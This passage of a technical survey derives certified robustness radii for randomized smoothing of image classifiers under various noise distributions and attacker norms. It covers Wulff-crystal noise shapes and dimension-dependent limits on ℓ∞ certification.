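The last factor tends to 1 in high dimension and is 0.9995 for d = 3,072. Uniform noise on a cube has b = √3σ and the radius b(2ρ − 1) = 2√3σ(ρ − 1/2). The two kinds of noise give nearly the same radius because the largest coordinate hardly varies in either. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the largest coordinate of the exponential noise averages 0.866 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and the uniform cube has a half-width of 0.866.

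In principle, the exponential noise's radius grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, while the uniform radius cannot exceed b. Yang and colleagues cite this as a benefit of fatter tails, but sampling makes it unusable in this case. With 100,000 noisy copies, the lower bound on ρ is never high enough for the logarithm to add more than about 0.0002 to the radius. Doubling the radius would require 1 − ρ to be around e^(−3,000).

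The same argument covers any density that falls as ‖z‖∞ increases. Integrating the slope by parts gives, again for ρ up to 1 − 1/(2d),

R = (2d/(d − 1)) · (ρ − 1/2) / E[1/‖z‖∞].

The radius is thus proportional to the harmonic mean of the largest coordinate, while matching the variance fixes the mean of that coordinate's square. The harmonic mean is never larger than the root mean square, and equals it only if the largest coordinate is constant. So in high dimension, no choice of tail can raise the certificate noticeably above the one for uniform noise, though a bad choice can lower it a lot.

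Zhang and colleagues multiplied the exponential density by ‖z‖∞^(−k) to thicken the shell, which makes the largest coordinate vary more. At matched variance on CIFAR-10, k = 2,972 reduces the radius by 1.5% and k = 3,070 reduces it by 59%. Yang and colleagues plotted both cases and concluded that a peak at the centre only shrinks the radius at a given ρ, so they saw no evidence for the thin-shell argument.

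### Independent coordinates

Suppose instead that the coordinates of the noise are independent and share a density that is even and log-concave, which means that ψ is a convex function of each coordinate. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of a single coordinate. Yang and colleagues proved that the tight ℓ1 radius is then

R = F⁻¹(ρ).

The proof runs the differential method in one dimension:

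1. Push along the first axis. The slope depends only on the first coordinate z₁, and because ψ is convex, it never decreases as z₁ grows.
2. The fastest-growing region of probability p is therefore the half-space z₁ > c, with c chosen so that 1 − F(c) = p.
3. The integral of the slope over this region is the density of one coordinate at c, so γ(p) = F′(c).
4. Since dp = −F′(c) dc, the integrand dp/γ(p) reduces to dc, and integrating from c = 0 to c = F⁻¹(ρ) gives the radius.

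The result is tight because the same half-space is the worst case at every step. A base classifier that returns the winning class whenever z₁ < F⁻¹(ρ) does so with probability exactly ρ, and a shift of F⁻¹(ρ) along the first axis lowers that probability to 1/2.

The theorem yields three radii that earlier papers had derived separately:

- Gaussian: F(c) = Φ(c/σ), so R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ).
- Laplace: F(c) = 1 − ½e^(−c/b) for c ≥ 0, so R = −b ln(2(1 − ρ)).
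- Uniform: F(c) = (c + b)/(2b) between −b and b, so R = b(2ρ − 1).

The uniform case needs an extension because its density drops to zero at the faces of the cube and has no gradient there. Yang and colleagues add a surface term to γ for the probability that crosses the faces. A shift along one axis moves probability across a face at a rate of 1/(2b), so γ(p) = 1/(2b) for every p.

The theorem also covers distributions between these three, such as the family Hayes used, with density proportional to exp(−|z/s|^p), when p ≥ 1. With p = 4, ρ = 0.9 and the variance matched at σ = 0.5, the ℓ1 radius is 0.668, between 0.641 for Gaussian noise and 0.693 for uniform noise.

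Against an ℓ∞ attacker, Laplace noise has no such exact formula, but the differential method still works. The attacker pushes every coordinate at once, so the slope is a sum of d random signs divided by b. In high dimension this sum is close to normal with standard deviation √d/b, so the radius is about bΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d. Yang and colleagues cite this pair of noise and attacker as one that Dvijotham and colleagues did not know how to handle.

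### How much the differential method loses

Both methods apply to the noise exp(−‖z‖₂/b), which has spherical superlevel sets. Yang and colleagues plotted the two ℓ2 radii against ρ in 2, 4, 32 and 1,024 dimensions. The differential radius was very slightly too small in 2 and 4 dimensions, and they could not tell the curves apart in 32 and 1,024.

The loss is easy to calculate in three dimensions. At ρ = 0.9, the differential radius is b ln 9 = 2.20b and the exact radius is 2.27b. At any instant, the region whose probability grows fastest is a cone with its tip at the input and its axis along the shift. Once the input moves, a new cone with its tip at the new position would grow in probability faster than the old one. The integral assumes a new cone at every step, but no single classifier can match them all.

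That comparison covers only one family of noise, and the loss can be larger for others, even in high dimension. One example is Pareto-type noise, whose independent, heavy-tailed coordinates each have density proportional to (1 + |z|/b)^(−4). This density isn't log-concave, and its logarithm is steepest just beyond zero instead of far out. The fastest-growing region is therefore a slab next to the centre, and its best position moves with the input. At σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the differential method certifies an ℓ1 radius of 0.224. A likelihood-ratio test on a single changed value shows that the true radius is at most 0.301, so the certificate may miss up to about a quarter of it.

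The worst direction can also change during the integration, as it does for Laplace noise and an ℓ2 attacker. The integral would then have to account for an attacker who starts in one direction and finishes in another. Yang and colleagues list no certificate for this combination of noise and attacker.

### Formulas by noise and norm

The table gives the main formulas. Those for uniform noise on a ball, and on a cube under ℓ∞ attack, come from the volume of overlap. All the others come from the differential method or agree with it. The last column uses σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and d = 3,072.

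| Noise density, up to a constant | Scale at matched variance | Attacker | Certified radius | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ | ℓ1, ℓ2 | σΦ⁻¹(ρ) | 0.641 |
| Gaussian | σ | ℓ∞ | σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d | 0.0116 |
| Laplace, exp(−‖z‖₁/b) | b = σ/√2 | ℓ1 | −b ln(2(1 − ρ)) | 0.569 |
| Laplace | b = σ/√2 | ℓ∞ | about bΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d | 0.0082 |
| Uniform on the cube ‖z‖∞ ≤ b | b = √3σ | ℓ1 | 2b(ρ − 1/2) | 0.693 |
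| Uniform on the cube | b = √3σ | ℓ∞ | 2b(1 − (1.5 − ρ)^(1/d)) | 0.0003 |
| exp(−‖z‖∞/b) | b = √3σ/√((d + 1)(d + 2)) | ℓ1 | 2db(ρ − 1/2) | 0.692 |
| exp(−‖z‖∞/b) | as above | ℓ∞ | −b ln(2(1 − ρ)) | 0.0005 |
| (1 + ‖z‖∞/b)^(−a) | b = σ√(3(a − d − 1)(a − d − 2)/((d + 1)(d + 2))) | ℓ1 | 2db(ρ − 1/2)/(a − d) | 0.588 for a = d + 10 |
| exp(−‖z‖₂/b) | b = σ/√(d + 1) | ℓ1, ℓ2 | b(d − 1) arctanh(m) | 0.641 |
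| Uniform on the ball ‖z‖₂ ≤ b | b = σ√(d + 2) | ℓ1, ℓ2 | 2bm′ | 0.524 |
| Independent Pareto, ∏(1 + \|zᵢ\|/b)^(−a−1) | b = σ√((a − 1)(a − 2)/2) | ℓ1 | (b/a) ∫ from 0 to 2ρ − 1 of dw/(1 − w^(1+1/a)) | 0.224 for a = 3 |

Here m is the value that one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere exceeds with probability 1 − ρ, and m′ is the value that one coordinate of a random point inside the unit ball exceeds with probability 3/4 − ρ/2. Like the Gaussian, the other noise distributions with spherical superlevel sets have the same radius for ℓ1 and ℓ2, and a radius √d times smaller for ℓ∞.

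Two entries differ from Yang and colleagues' summary tables. Their table of radii has arctan where their proof gives arctanh, and their scale conversion for the uniform ball is inverted.

Spherical noise need not match the Gaussian radius, even in high dimension. For uniform noise on a ball, the likelihood ratio is 0, 1 or infinite, so the certificate depends only on how much of the shifted ball lies outside the original. In high dimension this gives a radius of 2σΦ⁻¹(ρ/2 + 1/4), the same as the total variation certificate gives for Gaussian noise.

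Later papers still rely on these results. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) extends several radius formulas, including the Laplace one, to noise with a different scale at each pixel. Zargarbashi and colleagues use the closed form for Gaussian noise and refer readers to the recipe of Yang and colleagues for other noise.

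## 2020: the best noise shape for a given norm

At the same ρ and σ, the choice of noise can greatly change the radius. In the running example on CIFAR-10, the Gaussian ℓ∞ radius is about 40 times the radius for uniform noise on a cube, but the cube gives the larger ℓ1 radius. Yang and colleagues looked for the best superlevel-set shape for a given norm. For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, it is the Wulff crystal, a shape from the physics of crystals, though their proof covers only inputs on which the vote is close.

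### Uniform noise and the shadow of a set

Suppose the noise is uniform on a set S of volume 1, so that probability and volume coincide. The overlap argument that gave the radius for uniform noise on a cube works for any such set. A wrong-class region of probability p can include all the space outside S at no cost and keep its original volume in the overlap of S and S + δ. At worst it therefore gains the whole newly covered part, (S + δ) \ S, and the growth function is

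G(p, δ) = min(1, p + Vol((S + δ) \ S)).

With p = 1 − ρ, the smoothed classifier's answer is safe as long as the newly covered volume stays below ρ − 1/2 for every shift the attacker may use.

For a convex S, this volume has a simple bound. Draw all the lines parallel to δ. Each line that meets S does so in a single segment, and moving the segment a distance r along its own line covers a new length of r, or the length of the segment if that is shorter. The lines that meet S pass through its shadow, which is the (d − 1)-dimensional area that S would cast on a screen at right angles to δ. The newly covered volume is therefore at most

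‖δ‖₂ × (area of the shadow of S along δ),

and the two agree in the limit of small shifts. Yang and colleagues use the formula in that limit. Since it is an upper bound for longer shifts too, it gives a valid radius at every ρ.

For a shift of unit length in the attacker's norm, call this product the growth rate in that direction. It is the same for every p, and its largest value over the attacker's directions is the γ of the differential method. The certified radius is then at least

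R = (ρ − 1/2)/γ.

As before, only the corners of the attacker's unit ball matter, so the best uniform noise of a given volume comes from the set whose largest growth rate over those corners is smallest.

### The cube against an ℓ1 attacker

The corners of the ℓ1 ball are steps of length 1 along the axes, so against an ℓ1 attacker only the shadows along the axes matter. In the plane, a shadow is a width. Among shapes of area 1, a square has width 1, a disc has radius 1/√π and so width 1.128, and a diamond (the ℓ1 ball) has diagonal √2 and so width 1.414.

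The differences grow with the dimension. The table gives the largest shadow along an axis for each shape, at volume 1.

| Dimension | Cube | Ball | ℓ1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.128 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.209 | 1.651 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.420 | 2.208 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 1.646 | 2.714 |
| limit | 1 | √e ≈ 1.649 | e ≈ 2.718 |

A set's volume equals the area of its shadow along an axis times the average length of the segments inside the set parallel to that axis. For a cube of volume 1, that average length is 1. For a high-dimensional ℓ1 ball of the same volume, it is only about 0.37, so a short shift along the axis moves much more of the ball than of the cube outside its original position.

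The cube's largest axis shadow is as small as possible for a set of volume 1. By the Loomis–Whitney inequality of 1949, the product of a set's d axis shadows is at least its volume to the power d − 1. With volume 1 the product is at least 1, so the largest shadow is at least 1, which is its value for the cube.

Against an ℓ1 attacker, noise shaped like the attacker's own ball is the worst of the three shapes. Hayes chose exponents expecting such noise to work best.

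Comparing shapes of equal volume is not the same as comparing them at equal variance, which is how Yang and colleagues ran their experiments. In high dimension a cube of volume 1 has more variance than a ball or an ℓ1 ball of volume 1, so the comparison is a little too kind to the cube. Multiplying each shadow by the shape's σ corrects for this:

| Shape | Shadow at volume 1 | σ at volume 1 | Growth rate when σ = 1 |
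|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Ball | 1.649 | 0.242 | 0.399 |
| ℓ1 ball | 2.718 | 0.260 | 0.707 |

The order is unchanged, but the cube's advantage over the ball falls from 65% to 38%. The numbers in the last column are the densities at zero of a uniform, a normal and a Laplace variable with standard deviation 1, because a single coordinate of a random point in a high-dimensional cube, ball or ℓ1 ball has very nearly those distributions, respectively.

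### Definition of the Wulff crystal

For other norms the best shape is less obvious. Yang and colleagues construct it from the corners y of the attacker's unit ball. For any vector n, let

h(n) = the average of |n · y| over all corners y.

The function h is a norm, and the Wulff crystal is the unit ball of its dual norm, which is the set of points z with z · n ≤ h(n) for every direction n. For each n, there is a plane at right angles to n at distance h(n) from the centre, and the crystal is the region inside all of these planes.

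For an ℓ1 attacker in the plane, the corners of the unit ball are (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and h(n) = (|n₁| + |n₂|)/2. The planes perpendicular to the axes lie at distance 0.5 from the origin and cut out a square of side 1. The planes perpendicular to the diagonals lie at distance 0.707 and touch the square only at its corners. In d dimensions, h is the ℓ1 norm divided by d. DeMason (2024) notes in *Strong Form Crystalline Wulff* that the ℓp and ℓq norms are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ1 norm is therefore dual to the ℓ∞ norm, and the crystal is a cube.

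When the attacker's set has finitely many corners, the crystal has an equivalent description. A segment through the centre joins each corner to its opposite. The crystal is the average of these segments, meaning the set of points obtained by choosing one point on each segment and averaging the choices. Up to scale, this is the set of all sums of the corners with weights between 0 and 1, which geometers call a zonotope.

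| Attacker | Wulff crystal |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | cube |
| ℓ2 | ball |
| ℓ∞, 2 dimensions | diamond |
| ℓ∞, 3 dimensions | rhombic dodecahedron, with 12 faces |
| ℓ∞, more dimensions | zonotope of the vectors with all entries ±1, with no simpler description |

Every point on the surface of the ℓ2 ball counts as a corner, though the ball has none in the ordinary sense. The average h(n) is therefore the same in every direction n, and the crystal is a ball.

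The construction comes from a question about crystals. The energy of a crystal's surface depends on how each face is oriented, and in 1901 the physicist George Wulff proposed the shape that minimises the total surface energy for a given volume. A soap film has the same energy in all directions, so its shape is a round bubble. According to De Rosa, Kolasiński and Santilli (2020), Jean Taylor proved that Wulff's shape is the only minimiser, apart from shifted copies of it. The mathematics may be older than Wulff's proposal. In *Wulff Shape Isoperimetric*, Morgan (2021) reproduces a 1994 letter in which he reports that Mikhail Gromov traced the inequality for general norms to Hermann Brunn's dissertation of 1887.

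### Why no other set does better

In smoothing, h(n) plays the part of the energy per unit of surface with outward direction n, where n has length 1. The argument of Yang and colleagues has four steps:

1. Shift any set S of volume 1 by a small distance in direction y. New volume appears where the surface faces forwards, at a rate equal to the integral of n · y over that part of the surface. The forward and backward parts balance, so the rate is half the integral of |n · y| over the whole surface.
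2. The rate for the worst corner is at least the average over all corners. This average is half the integral of h(n) over the surface, which is half the surface energy.
3. By Wulff's theorem, the crystal has the least surface energy of all sets with the same volume and a finite surface area.
4. The crystal has the same symmetries as the attacker's ball. If these symmetries can carry any corner to any other, all corners give the same rate for the crystal, and its worst rate equals its average. No other set can have a smaller worst rate.

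Two examples in the plane show how other shapes do worse than the square against an ℓ1 attacker. A 2 by 0.5 rectangle has shadows of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, and the attacker uses the larger shadow. Splitting the unit square's area into two separate squares of area 0.5 gives a rate of 1.414 in both directions, because each piece uncovers its own new space. Step 3 also covers such sets, so the theorem does not require S to be convex.

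### Densities with other tails

Yang and colleagues extended the result to other densities by treating each density as a stack of uniform layers, one for each superlevel set. They compare even densities, meaning those with q(z) = q(−z), whose superlevel sets match in volume at every height. Among these, the density whose superlevel sets are scaled copies of the Wulff crystal centred at zero has the smallest growth rate at p = 1/2.

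The proof reuses the uniform case. For an even density, the slope at −z is the negative of the slope at z, so a region of probability 1/2 grows fastest if it contains every point with a positive slope. Its growth rate is the sum of the rates of all the layers, and the four steps above apply to each layer at its own volume. The argument fails at other values of p because the fastest-growing region then contains only the steepest part of the noise, whose location depends on the tails as well as the outline.

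Laplace noise against an ℓ1 attacker is an example of this rearrangement. Its superlevel sets are ℓ1 balls, and replacing each ball with a cube of the same volume turns exp(−‖z‖₁/b) into exp(−‖z‖∞/b′), where b′ = b/(d!)^(1/d). On CIFAR-10, starting from σ = 0.5, this lowers the growth rate at 1/2 from 1.414 to 0.521, a factor of 2.71, but it also raises σ to 0.554. Shrinking the cubes to bring σ back to 0.5 reduces the factor to 2.45.

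The conclusion is therefore narrower than "use the crystal":

- **Attacker.** The attacker's ball must be symmetric about the centre, and its own symmetries must be able to carry any corner to any other. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls qualify, and Yang and colleagues include the ℓ2 ball. An attacker who may either change one value a lot or all values a little does not qualify, because the smallest convex ball containing both kinds of change has two kinds of corner.
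- **Spread.** Fixing the volumes of the superlevel sets controls the variance only indirectly, as the Laplace example shows.
- **Vote.** The growth rate at 1/2 sets the radius only when ρ is barely above 1/2, where R ≈ (ρ − 1/2)/γ(1/2). These are the inputs that the smoothed classifier only just gets right.

Yang and colleagues were open about the last restriction and relied on experiments for larger ρ.

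They also asked which tail is best once the shape is the crystal. Let ‖z‖ be the norm whose unit ball is the crystal. For any noise whose density depends only on this norm, and for every k > 0,

γ(1/2) ≥ (d − 1)C / (E[‖z‖^k])^(1/k),

where C depends only on the crystal. The bound is nearly exact when the density falls steadily outwards and ‖z‖ hardly varies, which is typical in high dimension. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.016% for k = 1. The earlier finding for cubes, that changing the tail gains almost nothing, thus holds near ρ = 1/2 for every crystal.

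### Radii at equal ρ and σ

The differential method's formulas make it easy to check how far the cube's advantage extends. The table gives ℓ1 radii at σ = 0.5.

| ρ | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| 0.6 | 0.173 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.337 | 0.245 |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 0.569 |
| 0.95 | 0.779 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| 0.99 | 0.849 | 1.163 | 1.383 |

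At ρ = 0.6, uniform noise on the cube gives more than twice the radius of Laplace noise, as expected from the theorem. The reversal seen at ρ = 0.99 happens in two steps. Uniform noise is best up to about ρ = 0.933, Gaussian noise from there to about 0.954, and Laplace noise above that.

The growth rates γ(p) explain the reversal. At σ = 0.5 they are:

| p | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
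|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.798 | 1.414 |
| 0.25 | 0.577 | 0.636 | 0.707 |
| 0.1 | 0.577 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| 0.01 | 0.577 | 0.053 | 0.028 |

The optimality theorem concerns only the top row. Under uniform noise, a region's probability can grow at the full rate as the noise shifts, even if it starts near zero, because the region can be the space just outside the cube. Under Laplace noise, the growth rate is proportional to the region's probability, so a region that starts with little probability needs a long shift to gain much. A nearly unanimous vote therefore gives a much larger radius under Laplace noise. At σ = 0.5, 100,000 unanimous noisy copies certify a radius of only 0.866 for uniform noise, compared with about 1.9 for Gaussian and 3.1 for Laplace noise.

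For the ℓ1 norm one can prove more than the theorem does. Take any noise whose individual coordinates have symmetric distributions with a single peak at zero, and let the attacker change the value whose noise has the smallest variance, which is at most σ². A base classifier that puts a threshold on this one value limits the radius to the distance c that the noise there stays below with probability ρ. An inequality of Gauss for single-peaked distributions states that the noise exceeds c in absolute value with probability at most 1 − c/(√3σ), provided c is no more than 2σ/√3. Since this probability is 2(1 − ρ), it follows that

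c ≤ √3σ(2ρ − 1) for ρ up to 5/6.

The right-hand side equals the radius for uniform noise on a cube, so the cube is optimal at matched variance for every ρ up to 0.833, not only near 1/2. At ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the form of the inequality for larger c gives an upper bound of 0.745 on the radius, and the cube's radius is 0.693. At ρ = 0.99 the bound is 2.357, well above even the Laplace radius.

An operator can also certify a given radius with a closer vote by using noise wider than σ = 0.5. The next table shows the smallest ρ that certifies an ℓ1 radius of 1.0.

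| σ | Uniform on a cube | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| 0.75 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| 1.0 | 0.789 | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| 1.5 | 0.693 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The cube cannot certify this radius at σ = 0.5, but from σ = 0.75 it needs the smallest majority. Yang and colleagues trained networks with cube-shaped noise at σ up to 3.5, compared with 1.5 for the other shapes, because they needed the wider noise to measure the cube's certified accuracy at large radii. Whether a network can still win the vote under noise that wide has to be tested, and the cube did best in their ℓ1 experiments.

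### The ℓ∞ crystal and the ball

The cube does very badly against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can shift it along every axis at once. Its growth rate at volume 1 is d. The table gives the growth rate divided by √d for four shapes of volume 1.

| Dimension | Cube | ℓ1 ball | Ball | Crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.128 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.732 | 1.430 | 1.209 | 1.091 |
| large d | √d | 2.169 | 1.649 | about 1.649 |

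For CIFAR-10 the cube's entry is 55.4, about 34 times the ball's. With the variance matched, the ratio rises to the factor of 40 in the running example. The diamond is the best shape in two dimensions, but its counterpart in higher dimensions, the ℓ1 ball, is not the best there.

The crystal itself is impractical as a smoothing distribution for images. It is the average of 2^(d−1) segments, one for each pair of opposite corners of the attacker's cube, or 2^3071 segments for CIFAR-10. Averaging a random point from each segment would give a point in the crystal, but nearly always one extremely close to the centre, so the samples would not be uniform. Checking whether a point lies inside is also hard, because there is no short list of faces to compare it with. Yang and colleagues describe the shape as highly complex and connected with open problems in polytope theory.

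They use a ball in place of the crystal. With the scaling in the definition, the crystal's farthest corners lie on the axes at distance 1 from the centre, and its nearest faces are at distance 1/√2. It therefore fits between two balls whose radii differ by a factor of √2. On its own, this is weak evidence that a ball is a good substitute, since on CIFAR-10 the larger ball has 2^1536 times the volume of the smaller one. A better reason is that for most directions n, if the entries of n are given random signs, their sum is close to normally distributed. For n of length 1, h(n) is then close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so it is nearly constant across those directions, as it would be for a ball.

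Yang and colleagues estimated that, in the limit of high dimension, the crystal's growth rate is √e · √d, the same as the ball's. The calculation depends on the crystal's volume, which is a sum of determinants of matrices with entries ±1. They approximated these using a theorem on random determinants and checked the approximations numerically for moderately large d. They could not fully justify applying the theorem this way, so they call the result a claim rather than a theorem.

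We can prove a weaker result without the heuristic calculation. In high dimension, no set has a worst growth rate more than about 11% below that of a ball of the same volume. For any n of length 1, h(n) is at least 1/√2 by a known inequality for sums with random signs, so the surface energy of any set is at least 0.707 times its surface area. By the classical isoperimetric inequality, stated in *A Strong Form of the Quantitative Wulff Inequality* (Neumayer, 2015), that area is at least the surface area of a ball of the same volume. The ball's energy is about 0.798 times its area, and 0.707 is about 11% less than 0.798.

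A ball also has the smallest variance of all sets with a given volume, so matching the variance cannot change this small gap to the ball's disadvantage. Gaussian noise, whose superlevel sets are balls, is therefore nearly the best choice against ℓ∞ attackers when the vote is close. Its growth rate still increases with √d, and the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks accordingly. No choice of noise can avoid this loss.

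## 2020: limits on what any noise can certify

The comparisons so far held the noise variance fixed, because arbitrarily wide noise certifies any radius but makes the smoothed classifier useless. Yang and colleagues replaced the fixed variance with a weaker requirement, that smoothing keep distant inputs distinguishable, and asked how large the radius could be. Their theorem explains why no choice of noise can stop the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as d grows.

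### Useful smoothing

Their setting has two classes, and the noise may differ between inputs. A smoothing scheme gives each input x its own distribution q_x of noisy copies, without regard to the base classifier. Adding the same noise to every input is the usual special case. A scheme is useful, with parameters R, s and a, if it meets two conditions:

1. **Robustness.** Take any two inputs less than R apart in the attacker's norm. Every base classifier that gives a class at least 1/2 + s of the votes at one input gives it at least 1/2 at the other.
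2. **Accuracy.** Take any two inputs at least 1 apart. Some base classifier gives a class vote shares that differ by at least a between them.

R is therefore a radius that the scheme certifies at ρ = 1/2 + s. Under the accuracy condition, the total variation distance between the two distributions of noisy copies is at least a. If this distance were close to zero, no statistical test could tell the noisy copies of the two inputs apart, and no smoothed classifier could treat the inputs differently. Yang and colleagues consider the accuracy condition a very mild assumption.

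### Smoothing as a map

A smoothing scheme maps each input to a distribution. The accuracy condition forces the distributions of distant inputs to be far apart in total variation, and the robustness condition forces those of nearby inputs to be within 2s of each other. To see why the robustness condition gives this bound, suppose that the probability of some region A falls by more than 2s from x to a nearby input y, where it is q_y(A). Let a randomized classifier return the winning class with probability 1 − q_y(A)/2 inside A and 1/2 − q_y(A)/2 outside. The winning class then gets exactly half of the votes at y and more than 1/2 + s at x, so the scheme cannot certify the step from x to y.

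The question is now how well a space with the attacker's norm fits into the space of distributions without much distortion. Mathematicians answer such questions with a quantity called the cotype constant. For a norm ‖·‖, it is the smallest C₂ such that every finite list of vectors x₁, …, xₙ satisfies

E‖±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± xₙ‖ ≥ (1/C₂) · √(‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖²),

where the average is over random signs. A small C₂ means that vectors added with random signs cannot cancel much.

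With one vector of length 1 along each of the d axes, the square root on the right is √d. Every signed sum has all its entries equal to ±1, so its norm is √d in ℓ2 but only 1 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ constant is therefore at least √d, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10. In ℓp the signed sum has norm d^(1/p), so the constant is at least d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p above 2. The space of distributions under total variation has a constant C₀ that does not depend on d.

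The argument is short if we pretend that the map is linear. Let T(u) be the change in the distribution when the input moves by u, and let the attacker use the ℓ∞ norm:

1. A step of length 1 along any axis must change the distribution by at least a.
2. Adding these d changes with random signs gives a total change of at least a√d/C₀ on average.
3. Each signed sum is also the effect of a single step that changes every value by 1. This step has ℓ∞ length 1, so by robustness its effect is at most 2s/R.
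4. Therefore R ≤ 2sC₀/(a√d).

The real map cannot be linear, because total variation never exceeds 1. To deal with this, Yang and colleagues use two theorems that Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn published in 2018. Together they turn any map that meets the two conditions into a linear one, with a distortion of order (s/a)^(1/4)/R at most. The result is

R ≤ K · (s/a)^(1/4) / C₂, if s/a is below a constant c,

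where K and c are the same for every norm and dimension. For an ℓp attacker, R is thus at most of order min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)). This is a constant for ℓ1 and ℓ2, and falls as 1/√d for ℓ∞. The proof compares only pairs of distributions, so the rate holds even if the noise varies arbitrarily with the input. Later work derived further limits for schemes that change only the noise width.

### Gaussian noise reaches the limit

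For p of 2 or more, the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is at most d^(1/2 − 1/p) times its ℓp norm, with equality when every value changes by the same amount. Gaussian noise therefore certifies the ℓp radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ) · d^(1/p − 1/2).

Gaussian noise also meets the accuracy condition. Two inputs that are 1 apart in ℓp are at least 1 apart in ℓ2, so with σ = 0.5 their total variation distance is at least 0.68 in any dimension. The radius depends on d in the same way as the upper limit, so other noise can improve on it only by a constant factor.

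Yang and colleagues state that Gaussian noise attains the limit for every p from 1 to ∞. This needs a qualification below p = 2, where Gaussian noise fails the accuracy condition, although its radius at fixed σ, σΦ⁻¹(ρ), does not shrink with d. For example, two CIFAR-10 inputs that differ by 1/3,072 in every value are 1 apart in ℓ1 but only 0.018 apart in ℓ2, so with σ = 0.5 the total variation distance between their noisy versions is 0.014. Uniform noise on a cube satisfies both conditions for ℓ1. At the same σ, the total variation distance for such inputs is at least 0.43, and the radius is b(2ρ − 1) in any dimension.

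The constant ℓ2 rate is consistent with a bound that Wu and colleagues proved in 2021. The bound limits the ℓ2 radius to 5t/√d, where t is the radius of a ball that contains slightly more than a share ρ of the noise. For Gaussian noise, t is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites the bound as evidence that ℓ2 radii also diminish with dimension, but they do so only if the total length of the noise vector stays fixed while d grows.

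### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires s/a to be at most 1/162. Since a cannot exceed 1, this covers votes up to about ρ = 0.506. The proof as written gives no bound for more confident votes, although Yang and colleagues summarise the result as a limit on any technique that uses only ρ.

The accuracy condition is also stricter for ℓ∞ than it looks. Two images are 1 apart in ℓ∞ if a single value changes from 0 to 1. Such images almost always show the same object, so a good classifier need not distinguish them. Images of different objects usually differ in many values, and their ℓ2 distance tends to grow with √d. If σ grew at the same rate, the noise would hide single-value changes and violate the condition, but could leave the objects recognisable. The ℓ∞ radius would then not shrink as d grows. Whether real classifiers can tolerate such wide noise is an empirical question.

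### The noise each value needs

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reached a related limit at the same time, without an accuracy condition, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They asked how much noise is needed to certify a given radius. Their results cover any noise distribution that is the same at every input, and apply to certificates that hold for all base classifiers.

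They start from the same bound on total variation, here 2ρ − 1 for two classes. If shifting a one-dimensional distribution by r changes it little, then no interval of length r can contain much probability, so the noise must spread over many such intervals. In d dimensions, an ℓ∞ attacker who changes every value by r moves the input by r√d in ℓ2. At least d/2 such moves are at right angles to one another, and the noise must be wide in all of these directions. Adding up the directions gives a mean squared noise per value of

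σ² ≥ (r²d/800) · (1 − Δ)/Δ², where Δ = 2ρ − 1.

For p above 2, d becomes d^(1 − 2/p). A further argument shows that 99% of the individual values need noise variance of this order, so the operator cannot confine the noise to a few pixels.

The growth rate is informative, but the constant is very loose. For a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.9, the inequality requires only σ ≥ 0.034, while Gaussian noise needs σ = 1.36. Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. They also conclude that independent noise must be heavy-tailed. This can only apply to a single distribution meant to work in every dimension, because they also show that a Gaussian whose σ grows with √d is sufficient.

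### Explicit limits for common noise

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied narrower families of noise and obtained much better constants. Their main theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent and share one symmetric, continuous distribution with variance σ². The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the noise values and returns the winning class if the sum is below a threshold:

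1. The sum has variance dσ². By Chebyshev's inequality, the threshold that gives the winning class a share ρ of the votes is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − ρ))).
2. An attacker who adds r to every value raises the sum by rd.
3. The winning class falls to half of the votes once rd equals the threshold, so the ℓ∞ radius is at most σ/√(2d(1 − ρ)).

They also derived a limit for generalised Gaussian noise, the family that Hayes used, with exponents of at least 1. The table gives the ℓ∞ radii for two classes in units of σ/√d.

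| ρ | Certified by Gaussian noise | Limit for symmetric independent noise | Limit for generalised Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 3.83 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 6.07 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 7.07 | 8.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 22.36 | 10.51 |

At ρ = 0.9, no noise of this kind can certify more than 1.75 times the Gaussian radius. When d is large, the limit is close to the Gaussian radius itself, because the sum of the coordinates is nearly normal for any fixed distribution.

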